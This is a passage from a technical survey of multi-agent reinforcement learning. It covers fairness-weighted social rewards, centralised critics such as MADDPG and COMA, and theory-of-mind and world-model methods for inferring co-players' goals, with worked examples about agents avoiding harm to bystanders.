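The formula has a further weakness when agents can lose. Wei and colleagues handle negative returns by applying the same expression to the size of each loss and subtracting the result. At ρ = 0.2 with equal weights, losses of 5 and 5 then give a utility of −5, while losses of 10 and 0 give −0.31. The agent therefore prefers the less fair outcome, in which one party bears the whole loss. This hardly matters in games about collecting apples, but it does matter for modelling harm to bystanders, which is usually a loss.

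### Weights, scales and unknown values

Someone has to choose the weights in these rewards. Hughes et al. and Wei et al. tried many values and kept those that worked best for the group. This is reasonable in a game, but it doesn't justify giving a particular bystander a weight of 0.3 or 3. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), on choosing one policy for several parties, calls even equal weighting "a modeling and normative choice". In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen et al. (2024) suggest giving larger coefficients to those with lower expected returns, which is also a moral position, but at least an explicit one. The coefficients can also be abused, because an agent that gives someone a negative weight will work to make that person worse off.

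In practice the exact weight sometimes matters little. In the crafting game, every value between 1/90 and 1 produced the same behaviour, because the agent lost so little by returning the key and the benefit was so large. Almost any positive weight will work when a small loss to the agent prevents a large harm. The choice of weight becomes contentious when the agent's loss is close in size to the benefit to others.

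A harder objection is that different agents' returns may not be comparable. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling an agent's reward function leaves that agent's own best policy unchanged but can change the policy that maximises the sum. An observer who learns someone's rewards from their behaviour therefore cannot tell which scale is right. In the three-route example, recording the bystander's loss as 16 instead of 8 lowers the threshold for taking the detour from 3/8 to 3/16, although the bystander would behave the same way.

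Rescaling everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1 removes arbitrary units, but it also makes a person who might lose a minute count as much as one who might lose a leg. *Policy Aggregation* proposes voting rules instead. Under the Borda count, for example, each party ranks the options, and an option earns a point for every option ranked below it. Since the number of possible policies is enormous, the method scores a policy by the fraction of all policies that each party ranks below it. Because only the rankings count, the result depends on neither the units nor the size of a harm. With the agent and the bystander as voters, the shortcut, the detour and helping get two points each, and they would still tie if the shortcut killed the bystander.

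Finally, these methods assume that the agent already knows how others fare. The agents with social preferences got the others' rewards from the simulator. In *Be Considerate* the learner was either certain of the others' value functions or chose among a few candidates, and Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand. The experiments therefore show what an agent does with correct information about others, but not how it would get that information. Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and Klassen and colleagues suggest inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Wrong information can lead the agent to cause the harm it is meant to avoid. If it believes that the shortcut takes 2 points from the bystander instead of 8, then at a weight of 1 it values the shortcut at 8 and the detour at 7, so it takes the shortcut and the bystander still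 loses 8 points.

A person the designer forgot is even worse off, because someone with no value function in the set doesn't affect the reward at any weight. Penalties based on the agent's own options have an advantage here. Turner and colleagues' agent walked around the pacing person without any information about what people want. A designer could use both, with value functions for the people the agent is known to affect and a general penalty for everyone else, but this would protect the person in the wheelchair only if somebody had thought of the ramp.

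## Critics that take other agents into account

In *Be Considerate*, the designer supplied value functions for the people the learner might affect. An agent can also learn such functions from experience. In actor-critic learning, the critic does this by learning to predict future returns. What a critic can learn about other agents depends on its inputs and on whose rewards it learns to predict.

### Separate critics

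The simplest way to extend actor-critic learning to several agents is to give each one its own actor and critic, both using only that agent's observations and actions. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) calls this independent actor-critic. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which causes two problems.

First, each agent's environment changes as the others learn. If a co-player used to stop at a crossing but has since learned to drive on, the critic's old estimate of the value of entering the crossing is wrong, even though the agent's own observations look the same.

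The other problem is noise. Suppose ten agents each pick one of two actions at random, and they get a reward only if all ten pick the first. This happens once in 1,024 tries. In nearly all the rest, some agents pick the first action and get nothing. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) shows that in a similar game with N agents, the probability that a single sample moves the policies in the right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5ᴺ.

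### Central training, separate acting

An agent needs its critic only during training, to score the actor's choices, so the critic can use information that the actor will never have, such as every agent's observations and actions. Researchers call such a critic a centralised critic, and the arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces the idea to work on team decisions from the 1950s onwards that derives a solution for the whole team and then assigns each member a part.

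For a team with a shared reward, a basic version repeats five steps:

1. Each agent i picks an action aᵢ from its own policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where hᵢ is the history of its own observations and actions.
2. The environment returns one reward r for the team and a new observation for each agent.
3. The critic computes its error, δ = r + γQ(h′, a′) − Q(h, a), where h and a stand for the histories and actions of all agents together.
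4. The critic's parameters move so as to reduce this error.
5. Each actor's parameters move in the direction Q(h, a) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ).

All the actors use the same score in step 5, but each updates only its own policy. The critic estimates how well these separate policies perform together. A single controller that sees all the observations might perform much better.

Plain Q-learning cannot use extra information in this way. A Q-learner picks its actions by comparing Q-values, so its Q-function can use only information that will still be available after training.

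### MADDPG

Lowe and colleagues extended central training to agents with different rewards, including opponents. Their method, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), gives each agent its own centralised critic:

Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)

Here x describes the state, in the simplest case through the observations of all agents. The output is agent i's own expected return. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between Qᵢ and the target

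y = rᵢ + γQ̄ᵢ(x′, μ̄₁(o₁′), …, μ̄_N(o_N′))

where μⱼ(oⱼ) is agent j's policy, and the bars mark copies of the networks that change slowly, to keep the target stable. For policies that give each action a probability, the policy gradient is

∇J(θᵢ) = E[ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) · Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) ]

MADDPG itself uses deterministic policies, which output one definite action, such as a force in a certain direction. The gradient then becomes

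∇J(θᵢ) = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)/∂aᵢ ], evaluated at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

The derivative ∂Qᵢ/∂aᵢ measures how agent i's return would change if its action changed slightly and the other agents' actions stayed the same. The factor ∇μᵢ converts this into a change in the policy's parameters.

Including every agent's actions in the critic's input removes much of the instability. Given the state and all actions, the probabilities of the next state do not depend on any agent's policy, so old experience remains a valid record of how the environment works. What happens after the next state still depends on the policies, so the target uses recent copies of them.

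If the agent cannot look up its co-players' policies, it can infer them. Agent i keeps a model μ̂ᵢʲ of each co-player j and fits it to j's recorded behaviour by minimising

−E[ log μ̂ᵢʲ(aⱼ | oⱼ) + λH(μ̂ᵢʲ) ]

The first term rewards the model for giving a high probability to the actions j took. The second, the entropy H, keeps the model from putting too much probability on a few actions. The agent then uses the models' outputs in the target y, but it still needs j's observations.

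Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG on a task with a speaker and a listener. The speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the goal but cannot move, and the listener can move but does not know the goal. MADDPG pairs reached the right landmark in 84.0% of episodes. The same kind of learner with separate critics did so in 32.0%, and four other standard methods scored between 13.6% and 24.8%. Without a centralised critic, listeners tended to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. The speaker lost reward for a correct signal whenever the listener went the wrong way, so it had no consistent reason to signal correctly. MADDPG pairs that inferred each other's policies succeeded as often as pairs that knew them, even though the speaker's model of the listener was rather inaccurate.

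### Whose return the critic predicts

The speaker and the listener share a goal, but Lowe and colleagues also tested MADDPG in a chase, where predators gain reward by touching prey that loses reward when touched. Taking others' actions into account made the predators better at hunting. MADDPG predators touched prey trained with separate critics 16.1 times per episode, while predators trained with separate critics touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times.

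Agent i's critic is trained on a target y that contains only agent i's reward, rᵢ, so it predicts how the co-players' actions affect agent i. A critic can learn how agent i affects co-player j only if it predicts j's return or the agents share a reward that includes j's.

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and the first can block the second or yield to it. Their expected returns are:

| First robot's action | First robot | Second robot | Team |
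|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Yield | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The first robot's own critic scores blocking at 5 and yielding at 3, so the robot learns to block. More information about the second robot's movements would make these scores more accurate but would not change their order. A critic for the team's return scores blocking at 4 and yielding at 9, so the robot learns to yield when trained with it.

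MADDPG in fact learns the missing quantity. The second robot's critic, Q₂(x, a₁, a₂), has the first robot's action among its inputs, so it can estimate what yielding does for the second robot:

Q₂(x, yield, a₂) − Q₂(x, block, a₂) = 6 − (−1) = 7

But only the second robot's actor uses Q₂, and only to improve a₂. If the first robot's objective also included the second robot's return with a weight w, for instance through a social term in the advantage, the first robot would yield when 3 + 6w > 5 − w, or w > 2/7. Reciprocity methods such as the niceness network and Reciprocal Q-Augmentation also use estimates of how agents affect each other's returns.

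A critic can be trained without an actor, so a designer could train one for a bystander who takes no part in the game, given some way of scoring how the bystander fares. A team critic ignores effects on bystanders unless the team's reward includes them. If yielding pushed the first robot into the path of a cleaner, and the cleaner lost 20 points, the team critic would still score yielding at 9.

The estimate of 7 also depends on experience. If the first robot settles on blocking early in training, Q₂ will have few examples of yielding to learn from, and its prediction for yielding may be badly wrong.

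### COMA and the counterfactual baseline

A shared reward makes agents count each other's gains, but it doesn't show which agent produced them. When Guo and colleagues counted others' rewards half as much as an agent's own, the mean return in Cleanup was 1,780, compared with 970 under the common reward. They attribute this to agents connecting their actions to results more easily when some of the reward remains their own.

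An older remedy is the difference reward, which compares the team's reward with what it would have been if agent i had taken some default action. The designer has to choose that action, and usually has to run the simulator again for every agent. Foerster and colleagues replaced both with a centralised critic in a method called counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA). The advantage of agent i is

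Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′))

where Q predicts the team's return, a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, and the sum runs over all actions aᵢ′ open to agent i. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It is the return the team could expect if agent i drew its action again from its policy while everyone else did the same as before.

In the corridor, if the first robot blocks and yields with equal probability, the baseline is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5. Yielding has an advantage of 9 − 6.5 = 2.5, and blocking has an advantage of 4 − 6.5 = −2.5. Once the robot yields 90% of the time, the baseline is 8.5 and yielding has an advantage of only 0.5. The updates shrink as the policy settles, and Foerster and colleagues give this as a reason for COMA's steadier training.

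The benefit of holding the other actions fixed appears when a third robot joins. Suppose it either works, which adds 20 to the team's return, or rests, with equal probability. The ordinary baseline is V, the average over everyone's actions, which is now 16.5:

| First robot | Third robot | Team return | Advantage with V | COMA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | Works | 29 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
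| Yields | Rests | 9 | −7.5 | 2.5 |
| Blocks | Works | 24 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Blocks | Rests | 4 | −12.5 | −2.5 |

With V as the baseline, the first robot becomes less likely to yield whenever the third robot happens to rest, and more likely to block whenever the third robot works. The average advantage of yielding is 2.5 with either baseline, so these errors cancel out over many samples. COMA avoids them entirely. Its baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so it removes noise without changing the expected update.

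COMA also keeps the calculation manageable, even though the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Its critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of agent i, so a single pass gives every value used in the formula.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the computer game StarCraft. A separate agent controlled each unit and could see only as far as its weapons reached. The table gives the average percentage of battles won against the game's built-in opponent:

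| Battle | Best separate critics | Central critic, advantage from V alone | Central critic, Q − V | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

Switching from separate critics to a centralised Q − V advantage added 8 to 27 percentage points, and the counterfactual baseline added another 4 to 10. The shared reward covered only the team and increased with damage to enemy units, so agents that accounted for all their effects on their teammates also learned to destroy their opponents.

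Changing one agent's action at a time can undervalue actions that help only when several agents take them together. In five-agent Escape Room, COMA assigns a negative advantage to pulling the lever alone, although the team would gain if three agents pulled it at once. The baseline also holds all agents' current policies fixed afterwards, so it omits any effect on what the others will learn.

### Influence on other agents' Q-values

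Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, tried to measure how one agent's behaviour affects the others' Q-values directly. One agent, the influencer, evaluates an action a that it took on observation o. In the more accurate of their two versions, it does so in four steps:

1. It copies each co-player's critic.
2. It takes the recorded experience of all agents, with its own part fixed at o and a, as if it had repeated this behaviour many times.
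3. It trains the copies on this experience, to estimate what the co-players' Q-values would become.
4. It measures how far the copies' values are from the co-players' learning targets:

F = E[ (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ (Qⱼᶜᵒᵖʸ(x, μ(x)) − yⱼ)² ], with yⱼ = rⱼ + γQ̄ⱼ(x′, μ(x′))

The influencer tries to keep its own return high and the gap F small. Fayad and Ibrahim interpret a small gap as a sign that the co-players are close to their goals.

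That interpretation is doubtful. The gap is a prediction error, so it measures how closely a co-player's values match their targets and gives little information about how high those values are. Suppose that in the corridor the second robot's critic correctly predicts −1 after blocking, but predicts 4 after yielding when the target is 6. F is 0 for blocking and 4 for yielding, so an influencer that minimises F would favour blocking, which hurts its co-player.

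The full method also rewards exploration. The influencer gets a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour. The other agents lose reward for departing from their current policies, but they lose less when the influencer's behaviour is unfamiliar.

In four StarCraft battles, the method had a higher median win rate than six other methods, including COMA. It solved a two-agent task with switches and doors in 68% of attempts, compared with 46% for the best of three other influence-based methods. In Lowe and colleagues' speaker and listener task, it reached the landmark in 90.3% of episodes, compared with 84.0% for MADDPG.

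When three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, they collided 0.375 times per episode without the influence term and 0.185 times with it, though MADDPG agents did nearly as well, at 0.209. In one StarCraft battle, removing the influence term hurt performance much more than removing the exploration rewards. When every agent acted as an influencer, the team learned faster and won more often but used twice as much computation.

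The method did less well against an opponent. In a game where two agents hide their goal from an adversary, agents trained with the method reached the goal 95.2% of the time and a MADDPG adversary reached it 45.1% of the time. For MADDPG agents, the figures were 94.4% and 39.2%. In all these tests the cooperating agents shared a goal, so a teammate's success also benefited the influencer. The results therefore show that the term helps coordination, but not that an agent would give up reward for a co-player with a different goal.

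### What researchers use now

MADDPG and COMA introduced ideas that are still current, but Amato reports that neither method is widely used any more. Two versions of PPO have largely replaced them. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a centralised critic to estimate V and gives all teammates the same advantage. Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent an advantage that depends only on its own history, although the agents often share network parameters during training. *SocialJax* includes both, as does *Coordination Matters* (2026), a comparison of cooperative methods that leaves out MADDPG and COMA.

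Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem of rewards that need several agents. In one of their examples, three agents carry a fridge while a fourth does nothing. Their method, MACA, uses an attention network to estimate which agents' situations are closely related to agent i's. Its baseline is a weighted mix of three averages: over agent i's own actions, over the actions of its group, and over everyone's actions. The weights are learned and depend on the state. The table shows part of their StarCraft results, as percentages of battles won:

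| Method | Actions averaged for the baseline | 25 marines a side | Terran, 5 a side | Zerg, 10 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | Agent's own, with its own critic | 99.5 | 57.7 | 21.8 |
| MAPPO | Everyone's | 99.5 | 50.5 | 39.8 |
| COMA | Agent's own, with a centralised critic | 0.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| MACA | Mix of own, group and everyone's | 99.3 | 74.4 | 62.9 |

COMA's win rate never exceeded 7% in any of the 11 battles. Zhao and Xie also tried MACA's network with only COMA's baseline in two battles, and it won less than 1% in both, so COMA's network was not the cause of its low win rate. They cite a possible explanation from earlier work, which is that agents come to prefer a mediocre action that works with any partner over a better one that works only if the partners join in. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2017 because Zhao and Xie used different battles and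 built COMA into a PPO learner.

The ranking changes when agents' interests differ. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) is a set of environments in which agents both cooperate and compete. In one set of results, COMA had a return of 126,145, ahead of MADDPG with 93,894, MAPPO with 62,120 and IPPO with 31,450. In another, a fixed tit-for-tat rule scored about four times as much as MADDPG, and IPPO did worse than random play. A good record in StarCraft is therefore weak evidence about how a method will behave when helping a co-player reduces the agent's own reward.

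In *SocialJax*, MAPPO did well in Cleanup and in a game where agents can eat mushrooms that reward only the other agents. Its training was less stable than IPPO's, and in two other games it did worse than IPPO with a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that MAPPO's centralised value function encourages prosocial behaviour. The corridor example shows that it can do this only if the return it predicts includes the other agents' rewards.

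Even for teams, a centralised critic is not always better. Amato explains that, under mild assumptions, centralised and separate critics give the same expected update, because a separate critic already averages over what the other agents might do. A centralised critic handles changing policies better, but its estimates vary with every co-player's action, which makes the updates noisier. It also becomes harder to train as the number of agents grows.

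Giving the critic the true state instead of the agents' histories can also bias what the actors learn. Amato's example is a game with a tiger behind one of two doors, where agents can listen for clues before opening one. A critic that is given only the tiger's position has just two values, one for each position. It cannot assign a higher value to a history with more clues, so the agents open a door without ever learning that listening is worthwhile. The same bias could stop a robot from learning to check whether someone is behind a door before pushing it open. Giving the critic both the state and the histories removes the bias.

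Some researchers still build on MADDPG. *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (Walden, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a network trained to infer every agent's last action from two successive observations, and gives its output to the actor. Predators with this information learned to catch a fixed, well-trained prey faster than standard MADDPG predators did, though the comparison rests on one training run per method.

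Centralised critics normally stop learning when central training ends, because the other agents' observations are no longer available. Corder, Vindiola and Decker (2019), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Inference*, trained a network to infer the observations of agents that were out of range. This let MADDPG agents keep learning, and in three tasks they did as well as or better than existing actor-critic methods. Inferred observations are enough for an agent's own critic, which learns from the agent's own reward. A critic for another agent's return would also need that agent's rewards, which an agent outside a simulator usually cannot observe.

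## Theory-of-mind modules and world models

An agent that cannot observe others' rewards can still observe their behaviour, such as where another robot drives, what it picks up and where it stops. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the human ability to work out what others want, believe and intend. A theory-of-mind module is a learned component that gives an artificial agent a similar ability.

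A theory-of-mind module uses a record of a co-player's behaviour to infer the co-player's goal, its beliefs about the environment or its next action. The agent may then feed the result to its policy as an extra input, or use it to choose among ready-made policies or to plan ahead. The model behind influence rewards predicts only the next action, and some sequence models infer co-players' characteristics in context, without a separate module.

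Bayes' rule shows how behaviour can reveal a goal:

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) · π(a₁ | s₁, g) · … · π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

The left side is the probability that the co-player has goal g, given the t actions it has taken. It depends on how likely the goal was beforehand, P(g), and on how likely an agent with that goal would have been to take each action. Suppose a robot is heading for either a charger or a loading bay, and both are equally likely at first. Robots heading for the charger turn left at 80% of junctions, and robots heading for the loading bay at 30%. One left turn raises the probability of the charger to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%. If robots with either goal turned left equally often, observing their turns would not change the probabilities.

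### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and Song (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict agents from their behaviour alone. It has three parts, which *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts for agents that work in teams. They operate as follows:

1. A character network reads episodes from an agent's past and summarises its general tendencies in a list of numbers.
2. A mental-state network reads the current episode so far and summarises what the agent seems to want and believe now.
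3. A prediction network combines the two summaries and gives a probability for each action the agent might take next. It can also predict which objects the agent will pick up and which places it will visit.
4. Training compares the predictions with what the agent went on to do, and adjusts all three networks together.

Through meta-learning across many agents, ToMnet learns a general model of how agents behave, which it can adapt to a new agent after only a few observations. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it in simple gridworlds on agents that moved at random, agents that followed fixed algorithms and agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

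They also gave ToMnet a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she will look in the basket. ToMnet passed its version of the test. A robot would need to recognize false beliefs to prevent the accidents that Klassen and colleagues studied, such as someone slipping on a floor they believe to be dry.

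Researchers disagree about what the result means. In New Scientist's *DeepMind AI is learning to understand the ‘thoughts’ of others* (2018), Alan Wagner of the Georgia Tech Research Institute objected that an 11-by-11 grid is too simple to support a claim about theory of mind. A replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) examined a variant called ToMnet-N, which predicted movements accurately. However, about 10% of its training data consisted of false-belief scenarios, and the researchers attributed its success mostly to recognising patterns from training.

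*Machine Theory of Mind* judges a model of another agent by how much it helps with prediction and planning, even if the model does not match that agent's internal mechanism. By that standard, pattern recognition is good enough as long as new situations resemble the training data. But a module that has learned to recognise false beliefs in one gridworld may fail to detect them in a simulated kitchen.

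### Self Other-Modeling

ToMnet only observes. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built goal inference into an agent that acts. Their method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), works out what the agent's own goal would have been if it had acted as the co-player did. It uses a single network for acting and for inference:

(π, V) = f(s, z_self, z̃_other; θ)

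Here z_self is the agent's own goal and z̃_other is its guess at the co-player's. In each episode, the method goes through these steps:

1. The guess starts with equal weight on every possible goal.
2. To act, the agent feeds f its own goal and the co-player's most likely goal, and draws an action from π.
3. It then observes the co-player's action, a_other.
4. It runs f again from the co-player's position with the two goals swapped. The output is the probability that the agent itself would have taken a_other if z̃_other had been its goal.
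5. It adjusts the guess, but not the network, to make the observed action more likely: z̃_other ← z̃_other + η ∇ log π(a_other | s_other, z̃_other, z_self). The gradient is with respect to z̃_other, and η is the step size. The agent usually makes ten such adjustments and then returns to step 2.
6. After the episode, actor-critic learning updates θ from the agent's own reward.

Step 4 assumes that the co-player behaves roughly as the agent would in the co-player's position. It also assumes that the co-player has already guessed the agent's goal correctly, since the agent enters its true goal where the co-player's guess should go.

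Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM in three two-player games. In one, a coin game with different rules from Coins, each player has one of three colours and does not know the other's. Both receive the same reward at the end, n₁² + n₂² − n₃², where n₁ and n₂ count the coins the pair collected in the two players' colours and n₃ counts those in the remaining colour. A pair that collects eight coins earns 32 if the counts are 4, 4 and 0, but 16 if they are 4, 2 and 2.

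SOM earned more reward than an agent with no model of its partner and than two agents that learned to predict the partner's next action. Those two predicted about half of the actions correctly, but they picked up as many coins of the useless colour as of the partner's colour. They never learned to infer from their predictions which coins the partner needed, whereas a SOM agent gets the partner's likely colour as an input.

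In another game, one player must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks to a goal behind it. The player at the switch must ignore its own goal and infer the other's. SOM's lead was smaller in this game. An agent can recognise a role from its own policy only after learning to play that role itself, and correct guesses also came later in the episode.

Across the three games, the agents settled on the other player's correct goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes. In the coin game, adjusting this guess five times per step instead of once improved performance by 6.9%, while going from ten adjustments to twenty added less than 0.45%. SOM took longer to train than the other methods because it adjusts the guess at every step. All the co-players were trained agents built similarly to SOM, so these results do not show how well it would infer the goals of a player that behaves differently.

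### Intentions in Overcooked

Agents that train together often develop private conventions that fail with other partners. Cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without further training is known as zero-shot coordination. A common approach is to train one agent with a varied pool of partners. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that such an agent tends to learn a compromise strategy that works only fairly well with each partner. Their method trains several specialist agents and uses theory-of-mind networks to choose among them.

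They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it for 20 points. Training has four stages:

1. Ten pairs of cooks learn the game with random extra rewards for events such as picking up a plate, so that each pair develops its own habits.
2. Ni and colleagues then swap partners to measure how similar two pairs A and B are: s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)], where J is the return of the two cooks in brackets. If each original pair earns 200 and the mixed pairs earn 150 and 130, the similarity is 280/400 = 0.7.
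3. An algorithm groups similar pairs into clusters, and one specialist learns to work with each cluster.
4. One network per cluster, plus a global network for all clusters, learns to predict what a partner intends to do.

The networks choose from 44 concepts, such as taking an onion from the pile or delivering a dish. The training label for a partner's intention at any moment is the next of these actions that the partner performed. This assumes that partners never change their minds partway or act by mistake.

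With a new partner, the agent starts with a random specialist. At every step, all the networks predict the partner's intention from what the agent has seen so far. The agent then computes a distance for each cluster i:

Dᵢ = Σₜ Σⱼ KL( cᵢ,ₜ[j] ‖ c_global,ₜ[j] )

The sum runs over time steps t and concepts j. Here c is a predicted probability, and the KL divergence measures how far apart two predictions are. If the global network gives a 0.9 probability that the partner will fetch an onion, a cluster network that predicts 0.8 adds 0.04 to its distance, and one that predicts 0.2 adds 1.36. The agent uses the specialist whose cluster has the smallest total distance.

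Ni and colleagues paired this agent with ten unfamiliar cooks in seven kitchens. It matched or beat the single all-round agent in six kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. Performance fell when they removed either the theory-of-mind selection or the clustering. In the hardest kitchen, enlarging the pool of training partners from 5 to 75 helped this agent more than it helped the all-round agent.

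The exact intentions mattered less. Average scores were similar with 11 concepts, 6 concepts, or only the game's six basic controls, though the most detailed set did best. The module seems to need only enough information to distinguish types of partner. It also did better with a long memory than a short one, as expected when partners never change their habits. The unfamiliar cooks were trained by the same method as those in the pool, so human partners would be a harder test.

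### ToM2Vec

Agents built on large language models can describe a partner's thinking in words, but a sentence usually commits them to one guess. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, instead train such an agent to summarise its partner's reasoning in ten vectors, which can in principle represent several possibilities at once. The training partner is a copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B:

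1. The partner writes out its reasoning before it acts.
2. The method splits this text into eight chunks and records the model's internal state in the middle of each, as well as at the very start and end. This gives ten target vectors, z₁ to z₁₀.
3. The main agent, which sees only its own context, produces ten vectors ẑ₁ to ẑ₁₀. It feeds each internal state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word.
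4. Training reduces the loss 1 − (1/10) Σₖ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ), which is zero when all the vectors point in the same directions.

During play, the agent cannot see its partner's reasoning. It first produces its ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them in its context. This added about 1.2 seconds to a response that took 11.5 seconds without the vectors.

ToM2Vec raised the average score in Overcooked from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent given its partner's actual next action and intention scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half of the possible gain. The ToM2Vec agent also outscored the untrained agent when paired with partners it had not trained with. Its average score was 17.3 points higher with GPT-5.4, and it did better in every kitchen with Gemma 4.

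Results in other games were more mixed. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, the score rose from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25. In negotiations between six parties, the deal rate rose from 62% to 71%, but Sivakumaran and colleagues found no significant difference from any other method. Agents that had to catch an adversary together succeeded in all six games instead of four, but agents prompted to think about their partner also succeeded in all six.

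Further tests suggest that the vectors do carry information about the partner. Sivakumaran and colleagues measured how well the vectors predicted the partner's true reasoning, and found that vectors from the wrong kitchen or from a partner trying to sabotage the task predicted it less well. As a partner walked towards the dishes, reasoning about fetching a dish became more probable given the agent's vectors, and reasoning about fetching onions became less probable.

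### Reasoning about others' reasoning

A co-player may be modelling the agent too. To predict the co-player, the agent must then consider what the co-player expects it to do, which can lead to a long chain of guesses about guesses.

Deeper reasoning about another agent helps only if it fits how that agent reasons. Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. A robot of order 0 ignores the other and drives on. A robot of order 1 assumes that the other is of order 0, so it waits. A robot of order 2 assumes that the other is of order 1 and will wait, so it drives on. A robot of order 1 and a robot of order 0 or 2 therefore pass each other smoothly. But two robots of order 1 both wait, and a robot of order 2 crashes into one of order 0 because it wrongly expects the other to wait.

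Adaptive ToM, a method by Mu and colleagues, therefore estimates a partner's theory-of-mind order from earlier interactions. In Sivakumaran and colleagues' comparison, it scored 98.9 in Overcooked, 4.2 points above the untrained agent. Second-order inference remains hard for these agents. Sivakumaran and colleagues asked each agent a question with six possible answers about what its partner believed the agent was trying to do. The untrained agent was right 41.7% of the time and ToM2Vec 52.3%. Every method did worse on this question than on questions about the partner's own aims or next action.

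### World models

Knowing what a co-player will do is not enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on the environment. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how a situation will develop, so that an agent can try out actions in imagination. With several agents, planning works like this:

1. The agent condenses its observations into a compact state b and proposes many sequences of its own actions.
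2. For each imagined step, it predicts how the co-players will respond, what state results and what reward it will receive.
3. It scores each sequence by Σₕ γʰ r̃ₜ₊ₕ + γᴴ Q(b̃ₜ₊ᴴ, aₜ₊ᴴ), where h runs from 0 to H − 1. The tildes mark predictions, H is the number of imagined steps, and Q estimates the agent's return after that.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens and plans again.

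In Cleanup, for instance, an agent could imagine clearing the river while the others head for the orchard, and then the apples growing back.

Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *MetaMind*, combine a world model with a theory-of-mind module that learns from the agent's own behaviour. The agent first trains alone. It knows its own goal and beliefs, so it can learn to infer them from its actions and check the answers:

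ĝₜ = Ψ(a₍<ₜ₎, ĝₜ₋₁) and b̂ₜ = Ω(aₜ, ĝₜ)

Here the networks Ψ and Ω estimate the goal and the belief. As a further check, the agent feeds both estimates into its policy and compares the resulting action with the one it took. In a group, the agent applies the same networks to its co-players' actions and predicts their next beliefs and actions with its own world model and policy. It then merges the results into a "collective belief" for planning. SOM searches for a goal again at every step, while MetaMind's networks map actions directly to goals. Both methods rely on the co-player being similar to the agent.

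Wang and colleagues prove how similar it has to be. When the possible goals form a known list, the agent identifies the right one if

δ < γ̄/2

where δ measures how far the co-player's behaviour departs from the way the agent would pursue the same goal, and γ̄ measures how different the behaviour would look under the closest rival goal. If the two goals lead to behaviour 10 units apart, the co-player's habits may differ from the agent's by less than 5 units. Both quantities accumulate over the period of observation, so watching for longer does not help much if the co-player differs by the same amount at every step.

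The tests used 13 StarCraft battles with little training. The table shows the percentage won in four of them. DCWMC is an earlier world model whose agents exchange messages, and MARIE is one that needs central training:

| Battle | MetaMind | DCWMC | MARIE | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 95.5 | 72.1 | 96.2 | 82.3 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 80.4 | 46.1 | 72.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 29.8 | 9.5 | 23.5 | 5.2 |
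| Mixed team of 10 | 85.7 | 68.1 | 83.2 | 11.2 |

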